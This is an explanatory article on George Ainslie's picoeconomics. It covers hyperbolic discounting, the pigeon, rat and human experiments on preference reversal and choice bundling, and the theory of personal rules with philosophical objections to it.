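# George Ainslie's picoeconomics: willpower as bargaining between a person's present and future choices

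## The pigeon experiments and the hyperbolic discount curve

Picoeconomics is a theory of self-control that treats a person as a succession of motivational states with conflicting preferences. It explains willpower as the outcome of bargaining among these states. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie developed the theory from pigeon experiments he published in the 1970s, and set it out in two books, *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001). Ainslie's *Annotated Bibliography* traces the name to his 1986 essay "Beyond Microeconomics". The name distinguishes the study of bargains within a person from microeconomics, which deals with bargains between people.

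Ainslie set out to solve the old puzzle of why people break resolutions they still endorse. A smoker decides on Sunday to stop, lights a cigarette on Monday and regrets it by the evening, having learned nothing new about cigarettes. Many people see the lapse coming and take steps against it, so ignorance does not explain it. Impatience alone does not explain it either, because a merely impatient smoker would never have made the resolution.

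Economists had long known that people give delayed rewards less weight. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, the paper that first laid out the theory, quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that "a future feeling is always less influential than a present one", and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who put the failing down to a "defect of will". The standard economic model, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1937, takes the same percentage off a reward's value for each unit of delay:

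V = A × δ^D

Here A is the reward's value if received immediately, D is the delay, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of value that remains after each unit of delay. This formula, called exponential discounting, allows for extreme impatience but not for a change of mind. Suppose a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward are a fixed time apart. As time passes, both delays shrink by the same amount, so both values grow by the same factor and whichever reward was worth more remains so.

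The economist Robert Strotz saw in 1956 that people need not discount this way. He noted that their preferences often change over time even when they have learned nothing new, and he proposed that value falls with delay along an inborn curve, steep at first and flatter later. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) credits Strotz with being the first to explain that people pay to restrict their own later choices because their preferences will shift and they have to plan around this. Strotz gave no equation for his curve, observing only that any curve other than the exponential makes preferences inconsistent over time.

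### From the matching law to an equation

The equation came from animal experiments. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys, each of which delivered grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. He reported in 1961 that the birds divided their pecks between the keys in the same proportion as the keys delivered grain. Ainslie (2015) recounts that the rule also held for the size of the deliveries. In 1967 Chung and Herrnstein extended it to delay. When the food came some time after a successful peck, the birds pecked at each key in inverse proportion to its delay.

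This regularity, the matching law, describes a stream of pecks and payments. Ainslie's step in 1975 was to apply it to a single choice between two rewards. If the value of one reward is also inversely proportional to its delay, then value plotted against delay makes a hyperbola. A bare inverse proportion cannot be quite right, since it makes a reward with no delay infinitely valuable. The version in common use, which James Mazur published in 1987, avoids this by adding 1 to the denominator:

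V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k measures impatience. To compare the shapes, Ainslie draws both curves for a reward worth 10 units at once and 1 unit after ten units of delay, which requires a k of 0.9 for the hyperbola and a δ of 0.794 for the exponential curve. The hyperbola falls faster at first, dropping to about 5.3 after one unit of delay, while the exponential curve drops to 7.9. It then flattens more, and after twenty units it is the higher of the two, at roughly 0.5 compared with 0.1.

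A hypothetical example shows how the hyperbolic curve produces a change of mind. The choice is between 6 units now and 10 units one time step later, with k = 1 for the hyperbolic discounter and δ = 0.5 for the exponential one. Under either curve, the first step of delay halves a reward's value, so both discounters prefer the 6 units when they are available immediately, and their preferences differ only when both rewards are still in the future.

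| Steps until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: smaller | Hyperbolic: larger | Exponential: smaller | Exponential: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 3.54 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers the larger reward until the smaller one is half a step away, and then switches to the smaller one. This is a preference reversal, because only the time has changed. It happens because the extra step of waiting raises the denominator only from 6 to 7 when the smaller reward is five steps away, but doubles it from 1 to 2 when the smaller reward is at hand. The exponential discounter prefers the smaller reward at every distance, and would prefer the larger one at every distance if δ were above 0.6, so no value of δ produces a switch.

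### What the pigeons did

An animal whose preference is about to reverse has a motive to put the temptation out of reach beforehand, and Ainslie's first experiment looked for this behaviour. In "Impulse Control in Pigeons" (1974), a hungry bird could peck a lit key to get a small helping of grain at once, or hold off for a few seconds and get a larger one. Most birds took the small helping on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then offered a key of a different colour earlier in the trial. Pecking it only kept the tempting option from appearing, so that the bird had to wait for the larger helping. Three of the ten pigeons learned to peck the early key consistently. They left it alone in a control condition where pecking it did not remove the temptation, so they were not just pecking at whatever was lit.

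Only three of the ten birds learned to precommit, that is, to remove a later temptation in advance. Ainslie calls the learning robust but confined to a minority. The experiment is best read as proof that precommitment is possible in an animal without language or culture. It does not prove foresight, since Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, point out that ordinary reward learning could produce precommitment without any conscious anticipation of the lapse.

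Howard Rachlin, whose 1970 textbook carried the first description of Ainslie's experiment, did parallel work with Leonard Green. In "Commitment, Choice and Self-Control" (1972), their pigeons chose between a path that led to a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, delayed one, and a path that led only to the larger one. The birds kept both options and then took the smaller reward when the rewards were close, but tended to commit to the larger one when the rewards were further off. Deluty and colleagues (1983) found a similar effect with electric shock. Rats pressed a lever that committed them to a small, early shock, and so avoided a later choice between taking that shock at once and a larger one after a delay.

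None of this showed the reversal directly. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) did so in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, using six pigeons and two keys. A peck on the green key gave two seconds of access to grain after D seconds, and a peck on the white key gave four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. D, the wait common to both rewards, ranged from 0.01 to 12 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute, so choosing the sooner reward did not make the next trial start earlier. Three birds went up through the delays in steps, and the other three jumped to 12 seconds and came down. The experimenters changed D only when every bird's choices had settled, and the experiment took 320 sessions over eleven months.

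With almost no common delay, all six pigeons preferred the smaller reward. All six reversed their preference at a common delay between 0.01 and 8 seconds, and chose the larger reward on most or all trials when the common delay was long. When the delay was shortened to 0.01 seconds again, four birds returned to the smaller reward on virtually every trial, but two did not return to it at all. One of these two had gone through the delays in ascending order and the other in descending order, so the order of the conditions does not explain their behavior. Long practice at waiting may explain it, since Mazur and Logue (1978) had already trained pigeons to wait for larger rewards by changing the delays gradually over an extended period.

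The exponential model still fails despite the two stubborn birds, because it cannot account for the first switch at any value of δ. Those birds do suggest that a bird's choice depends on its history as well as the delay. The experiment also does little to establish the exact form of the curve. If four seconds of grain are worth exactly twice as much as two, Mazur's formula predicts the switch at a common delay of 4 − 1/k seconds, but steps of two seconds or more are too coarse to test that prediction.

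People at first seemed not to show this pattern. In experiments by Logue and colleagues (1986), adults who earned small sums of money over a laboratory session showed no reversal. But they could spend the money only after the session, so getting it a few seconds earlier made it no more valuable. Jackson and Hackenberg (1996) put pigeons in the same position by rewarding them with tokens, small lights above the keys. The birds could exchange these for food only after a wait that was the same whichever option they chose. Four of six pigeons then consistently waited for the larger reward. Ainslie reports that people do regularly show reversals when the reward is relief from a loud noise, or when money is delayed by weeks, months or years.

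Preferences can reverse even when the smaller reward is not immediate. Ainslie describes subjects who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but who did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. This result is hard to explain if only immediate rewards tempt people, as in the quasi-hyperbolic model that most behavioural economists have adopted.

### Whether the curve is a hyperbola

A reversal shows that a curve is not exponential, but it does not show that the curve is a hyperbola, because, as Strotz had noted, every non-exponential curve produces reversals. To identify the shape, experimenters look for indifference points, the pairs of amounts and delays between which a subject has no preference. In the invented example, the hyperbolic discounter values 6 units now as much as 10 units after two thirds of a step. If the 6 units are five steps away, the matching delay for the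 10 units is nine steps, an extra wait of four. For an exponential discounter, the extra wait is the same at every distance. According to the reviews that Ainslie cites, hyperbolas generally fit the results of such studies better than exponential curves do, and the advantage persists when the experimenters use auctions that give subjects no reason to misstate their preferences.

Processes that are not hyperbolic can also produce data that a hyperbola fits well. Kurth-Nelson and Redish averaged twenty exponential curves with different discount rates and got something very close to a hyperbola. They propose that a brain may run many such exponential processes in parallel. If so, Ainslie's curve correctly describes the animal's overall behavior but not the basic mechanism behind it. Similarly, the pooled answers of many people who each discount exponentially, but at different rates, will look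 hyperbolic. Only data on individuals can rule this out, which is one reason the pigeon experiments, which reported results for each bird, still matter.

Delay may also reduce a reward's value because the reward could fall through in the meantime. If the risk per unit of time (the hazard rate) is constant and known, the chance of still receiving the reward declines exponentially with delay. In "On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates" (1998), Peter Sozou showed that when the hazard rate is unknown, the average chance of survival is exactly 1/(1 + kD) for one natural distribution of possible rates. Someone who reasons this way will give answers that fit hyperbolic discounting on a questionnaire that covers near and distant pairs of rewards on the same day.

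But this person's preference should not reverse as time passes, because a reward that has survived five steps is evidence of a low hazard. In the invented example, the effective k falls from 1 to 1/6, so when the 6 units come within reach, the 10 units are still worth more, at 8.57. Risk can therefore explain the shape of the curve in many surveys, but it can explain temptation only if people and animals apply an inherited allowance for risk and fail to update it. The pigeons in 1981 had months of evidence that the grain always came, but four of them still went back to the smaller reward.

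Daniel Read raised a different doubt in "Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?" (2001). Many studies compare a short delay from today with a long delay from today and find a higher discount rate for the short one. That comparison mixes up how near an interval is with how long it is. Read compared a two-year interval with the three eight-month intervals that make it up. People discounted more in total when he divided the interval, which he called subadditive discounting. Hyperbolic discounting also predicts more impatience over the first eight months than over the last, but Read did not find this. His result weakens much of the evidence from human curve fitting. It does not affect the 1981 experiment, because Ainslie and Herrnstein held the lag at four seconds throughout.

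Ariel Rubinstein's alternative goes further by doing without a discount curve. In "Economics and Psychology? The Case of Hyperbolic Discounting" (2003), he suggested that people compare options feature by feature. Sixty days and sixty-one days seem much the same, so people choose the larger amount. Today and tomorrow seem different, so the delay also affects their choice. His experiments included choices that this procedure predicts and hyperbolic discounting does not. Similarity could also explain the pigeons' choices, if pigeons find 12 and 16 seconds harder to tell apart than 0.01 and 4.01 seconds. The two views are closer than they look, because Ainslie himself likens the hyperbola to the way animals judge weight, brightness and temperature, where proportions matter more than absolute differences.

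The most direct challenge to the claim that everyone discounts hyperbolically comes from fitting curves to individual adults. Harrison, Hofmeyr, Ross and Swarthout (2018) and Hofmeyr and colleagues (2017) analysed financial choices and found that an exponential curve fitted about half of the subjects better than a hyperbolic one. Ainslie accepts the finding but disputes its interpretation. He argues that animals and children discount hyperbolically, so these adults presumably once did too, and have since learned techniques that make their choices consistent without changing their inborn response to reward.

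The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test on adults, because hyperbolic choices then count as the raw tendency and exponential ones as that tendency under control. A test requires a measure of how people value rewards that is independent of their choices. A brain-imaging study by Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009) provided a first such measure. Young adults chose larger, later rewards more often than expected from the activity in their reward centres when they anticipated each reward on its own. This result is consistent with a learned correction but doesn't establish how the subjects acquired it.

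*Theory as data compression* (2026) compares the exponential and hyperbolic curves with a third, called constant sensitivity. This curve has no more parameters than the hyperbola but, unlike the hyperbola, can also represent people whose impatience increases with delay. If only the two older curves were compared, such people would tend to be classified as exponential, so the half of adults who seem consistent may include some who are inconsistent in the opposite direction to the one Ainslie describes.

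*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) cites three experimental papers, published between 2007 and 2011, which suggest a reversed-S curve in which value falls slowly at first, then faster, and flattens out only at long delays. It also cites choices about rewards with uncertain dates. Any curve that is steepest at the start, whether exponential or hyperbolic, implies a preference for gambles on timing. For a hyperbolic curve with k = 1, an even chance of receiving 10 units now or in two steps is worth 6.67, while receiving them for certain in one step is worth 5. People are often averse to such gambles, and a curve that begins with a slow decline would explain why. If that shape is common, the hyperbola is inaccurate at short delays, where temptation is supposed to be strongest.

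Researchers still use k to measure discounting. Nine of the sixteen studies in *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* reported it, more than any other measure. But calculating k assumes that the discount curve is hyperbolic, and a single number can miss differences that matter to Ainslie's theory. Kurth-Nelson and Redish show two people whose answers yield nearly the same k but whose actual curves differ. Their model predicts that one would precommit and the other would avoid it. In the model, lowering the curve's tail slightly is enough to eliminate precommitment for some rewards and delays.

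## Competing interests and the effect of choosing in series

Someone whose preferences reverse whenever a temptation comes near does not have one stable set of motives, so Ainslie describes such a person in terms of interests. An interest is the set of behaviours a person has learned because they bring one kind of reward. He borrowed the word from economics, and his website, Picoeconomics, compares an interest within a person to the coal interest in a marketplace. A smoker's interest in cigarettes includes buying them, lighting them and thinking up reasons to put off quitting.

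Ainslie treats two wants as separate interests only when one could gain by blocking a later switch to the other. Someone who likes both chocolate and vanilla ice cream may choose chocolate today and vanilla tomorrow, but has no reason today to prevent tomorrow's choice. A dieter who likes ice cream does have two interests. In the morning, the dieter would rather lose weight but expects to want ice cream after dinner, and will lose weight only by acting in advance to avoid eating it. The distinction depends on when each reward is stronger, not on how similar the rewards are. An exponential discounter could therefore have any number of desires but no opposed interests, because the ranking of two rewards would never change with time.

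Ainslie calls the self a population of interests and denies that any ego presides over them. He argues that because a person has one set of limbs and a narrow channel of attention, alternative activities must compete on a common scale. He calls this scale reward, by which he means whatever makes the activity it follows more likely to recur, whether or not it is pleasant. An ego would need a motive for favouring one side, and that motive would be another competitor. "We don't stand above this competition and choose; we are this competition," he writes. Given his definition of reward, it is close to a tautology that the most rewarding option wins. The testable part of the theory is how reward loses its force with delay.

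With hyperbolic curves, the interest that is strongest now may not stay strongest. Behaviour that aims at a distant reward succeeds only if it also keeps the person from later choosing a nearer one, so the long-range habits that survive include some protection against this. Short-range habits have protections too, such as excuses. Ainslie describes the conflict as limited warfare, because each side has to leave the other something. The prospect of becoming an alcoholic would put most people off getting drunk, and a plan for sobriety that ruled out all present comfort would not last either. The argument so far requires only that people repeat what rewards them, not that interests are agents in any real sense, which philosophers dispute.

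Ainslie also arranges unwelcome behaviours by how long a person prefers them. The preference lasts longest for compulsions, in which people trapped in rigid rules keep giving up harmless pleasures. Addictive activities are preferred for a limited period, from minutes for a forbidden cigarette to weeks for some binges. Itches, in Ainslie's broad sense, include tics, mannerisms and obsessive thoughts, which people keep giving in to without enjoying them. Ainslie conjectures that pain lies at the shortest end of the scale. On this account, attending to a pain brings an intense reward for a fraction of a second, followed by a gap with almost no reward. The cycle repeats too fast for anyone to notice its parts, so pain holds the attention of people who want to escape it. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, conceded that physiologists probably could not separate the two components, and offered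 a slower analogy. Pigeons that have to peck more and more for each helping of food come to prefer a break from the task, yet they peck whenever they can. The analogy makes the idea intelligible but is hardly evidence for it, and the rest of the theory does not depend on the idea.

### Four ways to forestall a temptation

Ainslie lists four ways in which people protect a long-range interest: outside constraints, control of attention, control of emotion, and personal rules.

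Outside constraints change what will be available later or how hard it will be to get, as the early key did in the pigeon experiment. People sign contracts, take drugs that alter their appetites and put money into investments that are hard to cash in. They also rely on the disapproval of others, which Ainslie thinks was the greatest check on impulses until about 1600, when people began to attach more importance to individual conscience. Social pressure does not help when a person can hide a lapse or is with people who share the temptation.

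A person who controls attention avoids finding out that a temptation is available. In Ainslie's explanation, people recall a brief label from memory before the details, and they may stop at the label if it marks an activity as a dangerous impulse. A smoker, for example, might avoid working out whether the shop is still open. The tactic is precarious, because someone who already suspects that the shop is open may by then prefer to know. People can also use it against their long-term interests, by ignoring important facts to stay comfortable.

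People control an emotion by stopping it before it gets strong or by cultivating an opposing one. Someone who expects to feel unwanted tenderness can work up anger beforehand. But this also takes away any pleasure that depends on the emotion, and a person who always cuts off sexual feelings early may lose the ability to enjoy sex.

None of these three methods explains how a smoker can refuse a cigarette that is within reach, with nobody watching, while thinking about it and wanting it. Ainslie explains this by the personal rule, a resolution to make the same choice in a whole class of cases. For such a rule to work, a series of choices must weigh more heavily against temptation than a single choice does, which is the case when discount curves are hyperbolic.

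### Adding up a series

With k = 1, a person making a single choice between 6 units now and 10 units one step later prefers the smaller reward, by 6 to 5 in discounted value. Suppose the same choice recurs every five steps and the person must decide the whole series today. Ainslie assumes that the value of a series is the sum of the discounted values of its members, and cites experiments by Mazur (1986) and Kirby (2006) in support. The totals below use δ = 0.5 for the exponential discounter.

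| Choices in the series | Hyperbolic: smaller | Hyperbolic: larger | Exponential: smaller | Exponential: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 6.43 | 6.19 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 6.19 | 5.16 |
| 5 | 8.21 | 8.30 | 6.19 | 5.16 |
| 10 | 9.07 | 9.71 | 6.19 | 5.16 |

When a person makes four choices together, the smaller rewards are still worth slightly more in total, but with five choices the larger rewards are worth more. Only the first pair includes an immediate reward, and there the smaller option is worth 1 unit more. Both rewards are delayed in every later pair, and the larger option is worth more by 0.43 in the second pair, then by 0.29, 0.21 and 0.17. These four differences add up to 1.10, enough to outweigh the smaller option's lead in the first pair. Bundling therefore lets the preferences that a person has when rewards are distant affect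 a choice made when one is immediate.

For the exponential discounter, each pair is a scaled-down copy of the first. The totals therefore keep the ratio of 6 to 5 however long the series is, so bundling does not change which option the person prefers.

The spacing of the choices matters too. If they are ten steps apart instead of five, it takes a series of twelve before the larger rewards are preferred. This implies that bundling should help more with a daily temptation than with a yearly one. In theory, a long enough series always favours the larger rewards, because their leads shrink so slowly that the sum has no upper limit. But the sum grows very slowly, and a person's future is finite.

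Ainslie makes the same point with larger-later rewards alone. He uses his two discount curves, on both of which a reward of 10 is worth 1 when it is ten units of time away. Four such rewards, due after ten, twenty, thirty and forty units of time, are together worth 2.15 to the hyperbolic discounter and 1.11 to the exponential one. With ten rewards at the same spacing, the total rises to 3.08 for the hyperbolic discounter but stays at 1.11 for the exponential one.

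The quasi-hyperbolic model, which adds one extra markdown for everything that is not immediate to an exponential curve, can also produce the bundling effect, so the effect does not by itself show that discounting is hyperbolic. Suppose that a person halves the value of anything that is not immediate and otherwise does not discount at all. In a single choice the person again prefers the smaller reward, by 6 to 5, but over two choices together prefers the larger, by 10 to 9. Ainslie accepts this, but objects that it works only for people who are already patient about everything beyond the present moment, and that patience is what he wants to explain. Showing that bundling works in adults cannot settle his objection, because the objection is about where self-control comes from.

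### The bundling experiments

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello ran the first of these tests with people in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest early sum of money that each undergraduate preferred to a larger, later one. The students then faced five choices between these sums, several days apart. In the free condition, they made each choice when it came. In the forced condition, they chose once, at the start, for all five occasions. Ainslie reports that a much larger proportion took the larger, later rewards in the forced condition, and that the same happened with slices of pizza instead of money.

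In a third condition, called "suggested", the students were as free to choose as in the first, but the researchers told them that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". Their rate of patient choices fell between those of the other two groups. The suggestion had a statistically significant effect for pizza but not for money.

Rats presumably don't add up the rewards or think that patience looks sensible, which are two reasons students might choose differently for a series. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered 150 microlitres of sugar water after three seconds, and the other immediately delivered an amount that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. In the single condition, each press produced one delivery. In the bundled condition, each press produced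 the chosen delivery three times in a row, at intervals that did not depend on the choice.

The rats chose the delayed reward more often in the bundled condition, most visibly when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres and they did not overwhelmingly favour either lever. The difference was much clearer in the first 36 sessions (F = 31.9, p < .001) than in the last 36 (F = 7.0, p = .03). A small shift is enough to fit the theory. For a rat with a k of 0.5 per second, the immediate amount equal in value to the delayed 150 microlitres would be 60 microlitres for single deliveries and 75 for bundles of three.

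The bundled rats got three times as much sugar water per choice and were full after about 19 free choices instead of 54. Ainslie and Monterosso planned further analyses of only the early trials in each session to limit the effect of satiation.

In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues looked for the effect in people prone to addiction. Thirty smokers and thirty non-smokers at the University of Cape Town made four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum in one day and a larger one in ten days. The researchers paid out every choice and used free, suggested and forced conditions like those of Kirby and Guastello. Smokers chose the larger sum more often when the series was suggested or forced, and the effect grew with repetition. Non-smokers showed no effect in either condition.

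The researchers had predicted that non-smokers would benefit less, on the grounds that they already think of their choices as a series. That is possible, but Kirby and Guastello found their effect in student volunteers not selected for any addiction. The groups were also small, with about ten smokers per condition if the split was even. The timing of the rewards does favour the hyperbola over the quasi-hyperbolic model. Neither sum was available on the day of the choice, so under the quasi-hyperbolic model the extra markdown should have applied to both, and bundling should have made no difference unless "immediate" can mean tomorrow.

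Earlier bundling experiments shared a flaw. A series of rewards is also a larger total, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this flaw by holding the totals constant. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500, starting now, and $1,000, starting after a delay. The money came in one, three or nine equal instalments. They adjusted the delay, which was also the interval between instalments, until the two options were about equally attractive. On average, people would wait 266 days for the larger sum when it came as a single payment, 443 days per instalment with three, and 715 days per instalment with nine. These figures exclude 30 people who failed attention checks, but including them did not change the conclusions.

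This design also tested how well the summed hyperbolic formula predicts choices. A person's answer to the single choice fixes k, and the formula then predicts the other two answers without further adjustment. It predicts waits 1.53 times as long for three instalments and 2.45 times as long for nine. The actual averages were 1.66 and 2.69 times as long, within about 10 per cent of the predictions. The formula was much less accurate for individuals, with the standard deviation of the errors corresponding to a factor of about seven for three instalments and about nine for nine. The average errors were not significantly different from zero, but because of this scatter Stein and Madden could not show that they were negligible either.

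A follow-up fitted the formula less closely. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, gave 302 smokers hypothetical choices about either gaining or losing money. With losses, the patient choice is to take a smaller loss now to avoid a larger one later. The researchers first estimated the delay at which $900 lost half its value for each person, and used that period as both the delay and the interval between instalments. They then looked for the sooner amount each person considered equal to the later $900.

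Bundles of three and nine both made the smokers more patient than single outcomes did, and the effect was larger for losses. But the difference between three and nine was not significant. The summed formula predicts equivalent amounts of $450 for a single outcome, $532 for three and $614 for nine, but the average for a single outcome was already above $540. Stein and colleagues suspect their measures, because the two tasks gave inconsistent estimates of discounting and the second may have been too coarse to detect a further rise. The overall effect was also smaller than in the 2021 experiment, with bundle size accounting for 3.5 per cent of the variance not due to other factors, compared with 10 per cent in 2021.

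In all these experiments, except in the suggested conditions, one choice committed the subject to the whole series. The experiments test whether discounted values add up, and on the whole the values do. Smokers are not committed this way. If they believe they will abstain from tomorrow onwards, smoking today is more attractive than abstaining throughout. Some consumer researchers therefore argue that seeing a choice as one of a series weakens self-control, because people indulge now and expect to do better next time.

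Ainslie argues that people treat the present choice as evidence about the later ones, and only the suggested condition tests this. The results there are weaker. The effect was significant for pizza but not for money in one experiment, and for smokers but not for non-smokers in the other. The comparison may understate the effect, since students in the free condition may have noticed on their own that the choices formed a series. It may also overstate it, because telling people that one choice indicates all the rest is a fairly obvious hint about which choice the experimenter would approve of.

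## Personal rules: how predicting oneself becomes willpower, and what it costs

Ainslie's first account of what ties a smoker's separate choices together, in 1975, was the private side bet. In an ordinary side bet, a smoker might agree to pay a friend $100 if she smokes before Christmas. A cigarette that would do almost no harm by itself then costs her $100. A private side bet discourages smoking in the same way, but the stake is the benefits she expects from quitting. If she smokes, she no longer expects to quit, and so loses those benefits. Ainslie explains oaths in the same way. Someone who swears an oath marks out a set of acts and from then on performs or fails to perform them as a set. This gives her extra motivation, which believers attribute to the god they swore by.

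Ainslie later renamed private side bets "personal rules." Most people acquire such rules without deliberately deciding to. Someone who notices that one late morning leads to others may eventually find that she "cannot" stay in bed after the alarm rings.

The philosopher Michael Bratman discusses the theory in "Planning and Temptation", a chapter of his *Faces of Intention* (1999), using the example of a pianist who plays at a club every night. Before each performance he has dinner with a friend who offers him good wine, which makes him play worse. Each morning he prefers to refuse the wine that evening, but at dinner he prefers to drink it. On Ainslie's account, the pianist can refuse if he treats tonight's choice as a sign of what he will do at later dinners. Drinking tonight would then damage his confidence in a long run of good performances, as well as tonight's performance. This is recursive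 self-prediction, because his forecast of later choices affects what he does tonight, which in turn changes the forecast. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) distinguishes this kind of resolve from suppressing an urge.

### The temptation of "just this once"

The choice between 6 units now and 10 units one step later shows what the pianist is up against. Suppose that he faces it five times, at intervals of five steps, with k = 1. At the first choice, with the smaller reward at hand, the possible outcomes have these discounted values:

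| | Waits at all later choices | Takes the 6 units at all later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Waits today | 8.30 | 7.21 |
| Takes the 6 units today | 9.30 | 8.21 |

Taking the 6 units today is worth 1 unit more whatever happens later, yet always waiting is worth more than never waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. In Ainslie's version, the players are a person's successive motivational states. In each state, the person prefers to wait on other occasions, because the larger reward is worth more than the smaller one when both are distant, but prefers to make an exception now. Ainslie calls the partial cooperation these states can reach intertemporal bargaining.

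The highest figure in the table is for lapsing today and waiting every time after that, so a person can understand that patience is better in the long run and still lapse. The plan is bad because the lapse may change what happens later.

To see how large that change must be, suppose the later choices will be either all patient or all impulsive. Later patience is worth 1.10 units more than later impulsiveness, and waiting today loses 1 unit. Waiting is therefore better only if it raises the probability of later patience by more than 0.91. If there are ten choices in all, later patience is worth 1.63 units more, and the required increase drops to 0.61.

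These conditions are hard to meet. In either example, a smoker has no reason to abstain today if she thinks she would still have only a 50% chance of abstaining later. A smoker who is sure she will quit tomorrow whatever she does now also has no reason to abstain. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, compares the first smoker's condition to bankruptcy, because she has broken so many resolutions that she cannot believe a new one. He interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to commit to sobriety one day at a time as a way to start again with very little trust in oneself.

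The series also has to be open-ended. If there were only five choices, four would remain when the person reached the second, too few to make waiting worth more. The person would take the 6 units then, and anyone who foresaw this would have no reason to wait at the first choice. A rule can hold only while a long enough run of similar choices lies ahead, as it usually does with cigarettes. By the same reasoning, the pianist's rule should weaken in the last week of his engagement at the club.

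### Exceptions and bright lines

Self-control therefore depends largely on how a person classifies each choice. If the pianist can find a convincing reason why tonight is different, his forecast for other nights stays the same and the wine spoils only one performance. Ainslie gives the example of a dieter at Thanksgiving dinner. She could make an exception for major holidays, for meals in company, or for food that would otherwise go to waste. If she sees Thanksgiving as clearly different from Sundays and a cousin's birthday, she can eat the dinner and still expect to lose weight. Otherwise she will find similar reasons every week. Psychoanalysts call finding such reasons rationalisation, and it is hard to guard against because some principle will excuse almost any case.

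Ainslie sets three requirements for a rule that a person can keep without changing it. First, it must cover enough choices. In the example, four are too few even if waiting today guarantees patience at the other three. Second, it must be clear enough for the person to recognise a lapse. Third, its criteria must not depend on the person's own behaviour. A man who allows himself a drink only after a quarrel, for instance, can start one to justify drinking.

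A personal rule is easiest to make clear where there is a natural boundary, which lawyers call a bright line, such as the one between no drinks and one. A limit of two drinks has no such boundary, because the reasons for having a second drink usually apply to a third. People who eat or spend too much can't stop eating or spending entirely, so they have to make one diet or budget stand out from the others they might retreat to.

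Someone who has never had trouble with alcohol doesn't need a bright line and can stop at two drinks or follow no rule at all. Many alcoholics have tried limits of two drinks, or three, or stopping when they feel high, and have broken every one, so only a line at zero drinks is still credible. Alcoholics Anonymous tells its members that they are helpless against alcohol. Ainslie thinks that members who abstain are still using willpower, since each drink endangers all their later sobriety, but that they feel helpless because they had no part in choosing the line.

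### Bratman's objections

Bratman doubts that the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma gives the pianist a reason to refuse the wine. When two people play the game repeatedly, a player who has been cheated can retaliate in the next round, but tomorrow's pianist can do nothing to tonight's, who will already have enjoyed his wine. Bratman also objects that refusing tonight is only evidence that the pianist will refuse on other nights, and does not cause him to. Scott-Kakures (2002), in a review of Ainslie's second book, *Breakdown of Will*, thought this worry was still pressing. A pianist who reasons that he abstained yesterday and so will abstain today seems to be predicting his behaviour instead of deciding what to do.

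The objection about evidence resembles a dispute in decision theory over Newcomb's problem. A being who is very good at predicting people's choices filled two boxes last night. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the being predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever they contain, just as taking the 6 units is worth 1 unit more whatever happens later. But if the predictor is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the figure in Richard Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), people who take one box receive $999,000 on average, and people who take both receive $2,000. Orthodox decision theory still recommends taking both, because nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the boxes. On that view, if abstaining is only a good sign, a smoker who abstains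 for the sake of the sign makes the same mistake as someone who takes one box.

Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, replies that in ordinary temptation the person is predicting his own behavior, and the prediction can still change. Tomorrow the pianist will remember what he did tonight. If he refused, he will have more confidence in his resolution, and so more to lose by drinking, than if he drank. Tonight's choice is therefore both evidence about his later choices and a cause of them, because he will later treat it as a precedent.

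Ainslie describes a game for a lecture audience to show that this can happen without punishment. He goes along the rows and asks each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". Anyone who cooperates earns a dime for everybody in the room, and anyone who defects earns a dollar only for themselves. The game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played. With exactly twenty players, everyone gets $2 if all cooperate and $1 if all defect. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it persuades at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Each person plays only once, so nobody has a reason to punish anyone. A player who defects can still end up with less money, because later players may take it as a sign of how the game is going and defect too.

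This reply meets the objection about punishment and explains how a present choice can influence later ones, but it explains less well why a later self should follow the precedent. Tomorrow the pianist will again value the wine more than one good performance, whatever he did tonight. Tonight's refusal will help him then only if he believes that tomorrow's choice will influence the next one, and so on for every dinner after that. He has a reason to refuse every time if he always believes this, and a reason to drink every time if he never does. Both patterns sustain themselves, and the discount curve does not determine which one he falls into. Ainslie can welcome this, since sobriety and relapse do seem to reinforce themselves. But his reply better explains how people keep a resolution they already half believe in than how they come to believe in it.

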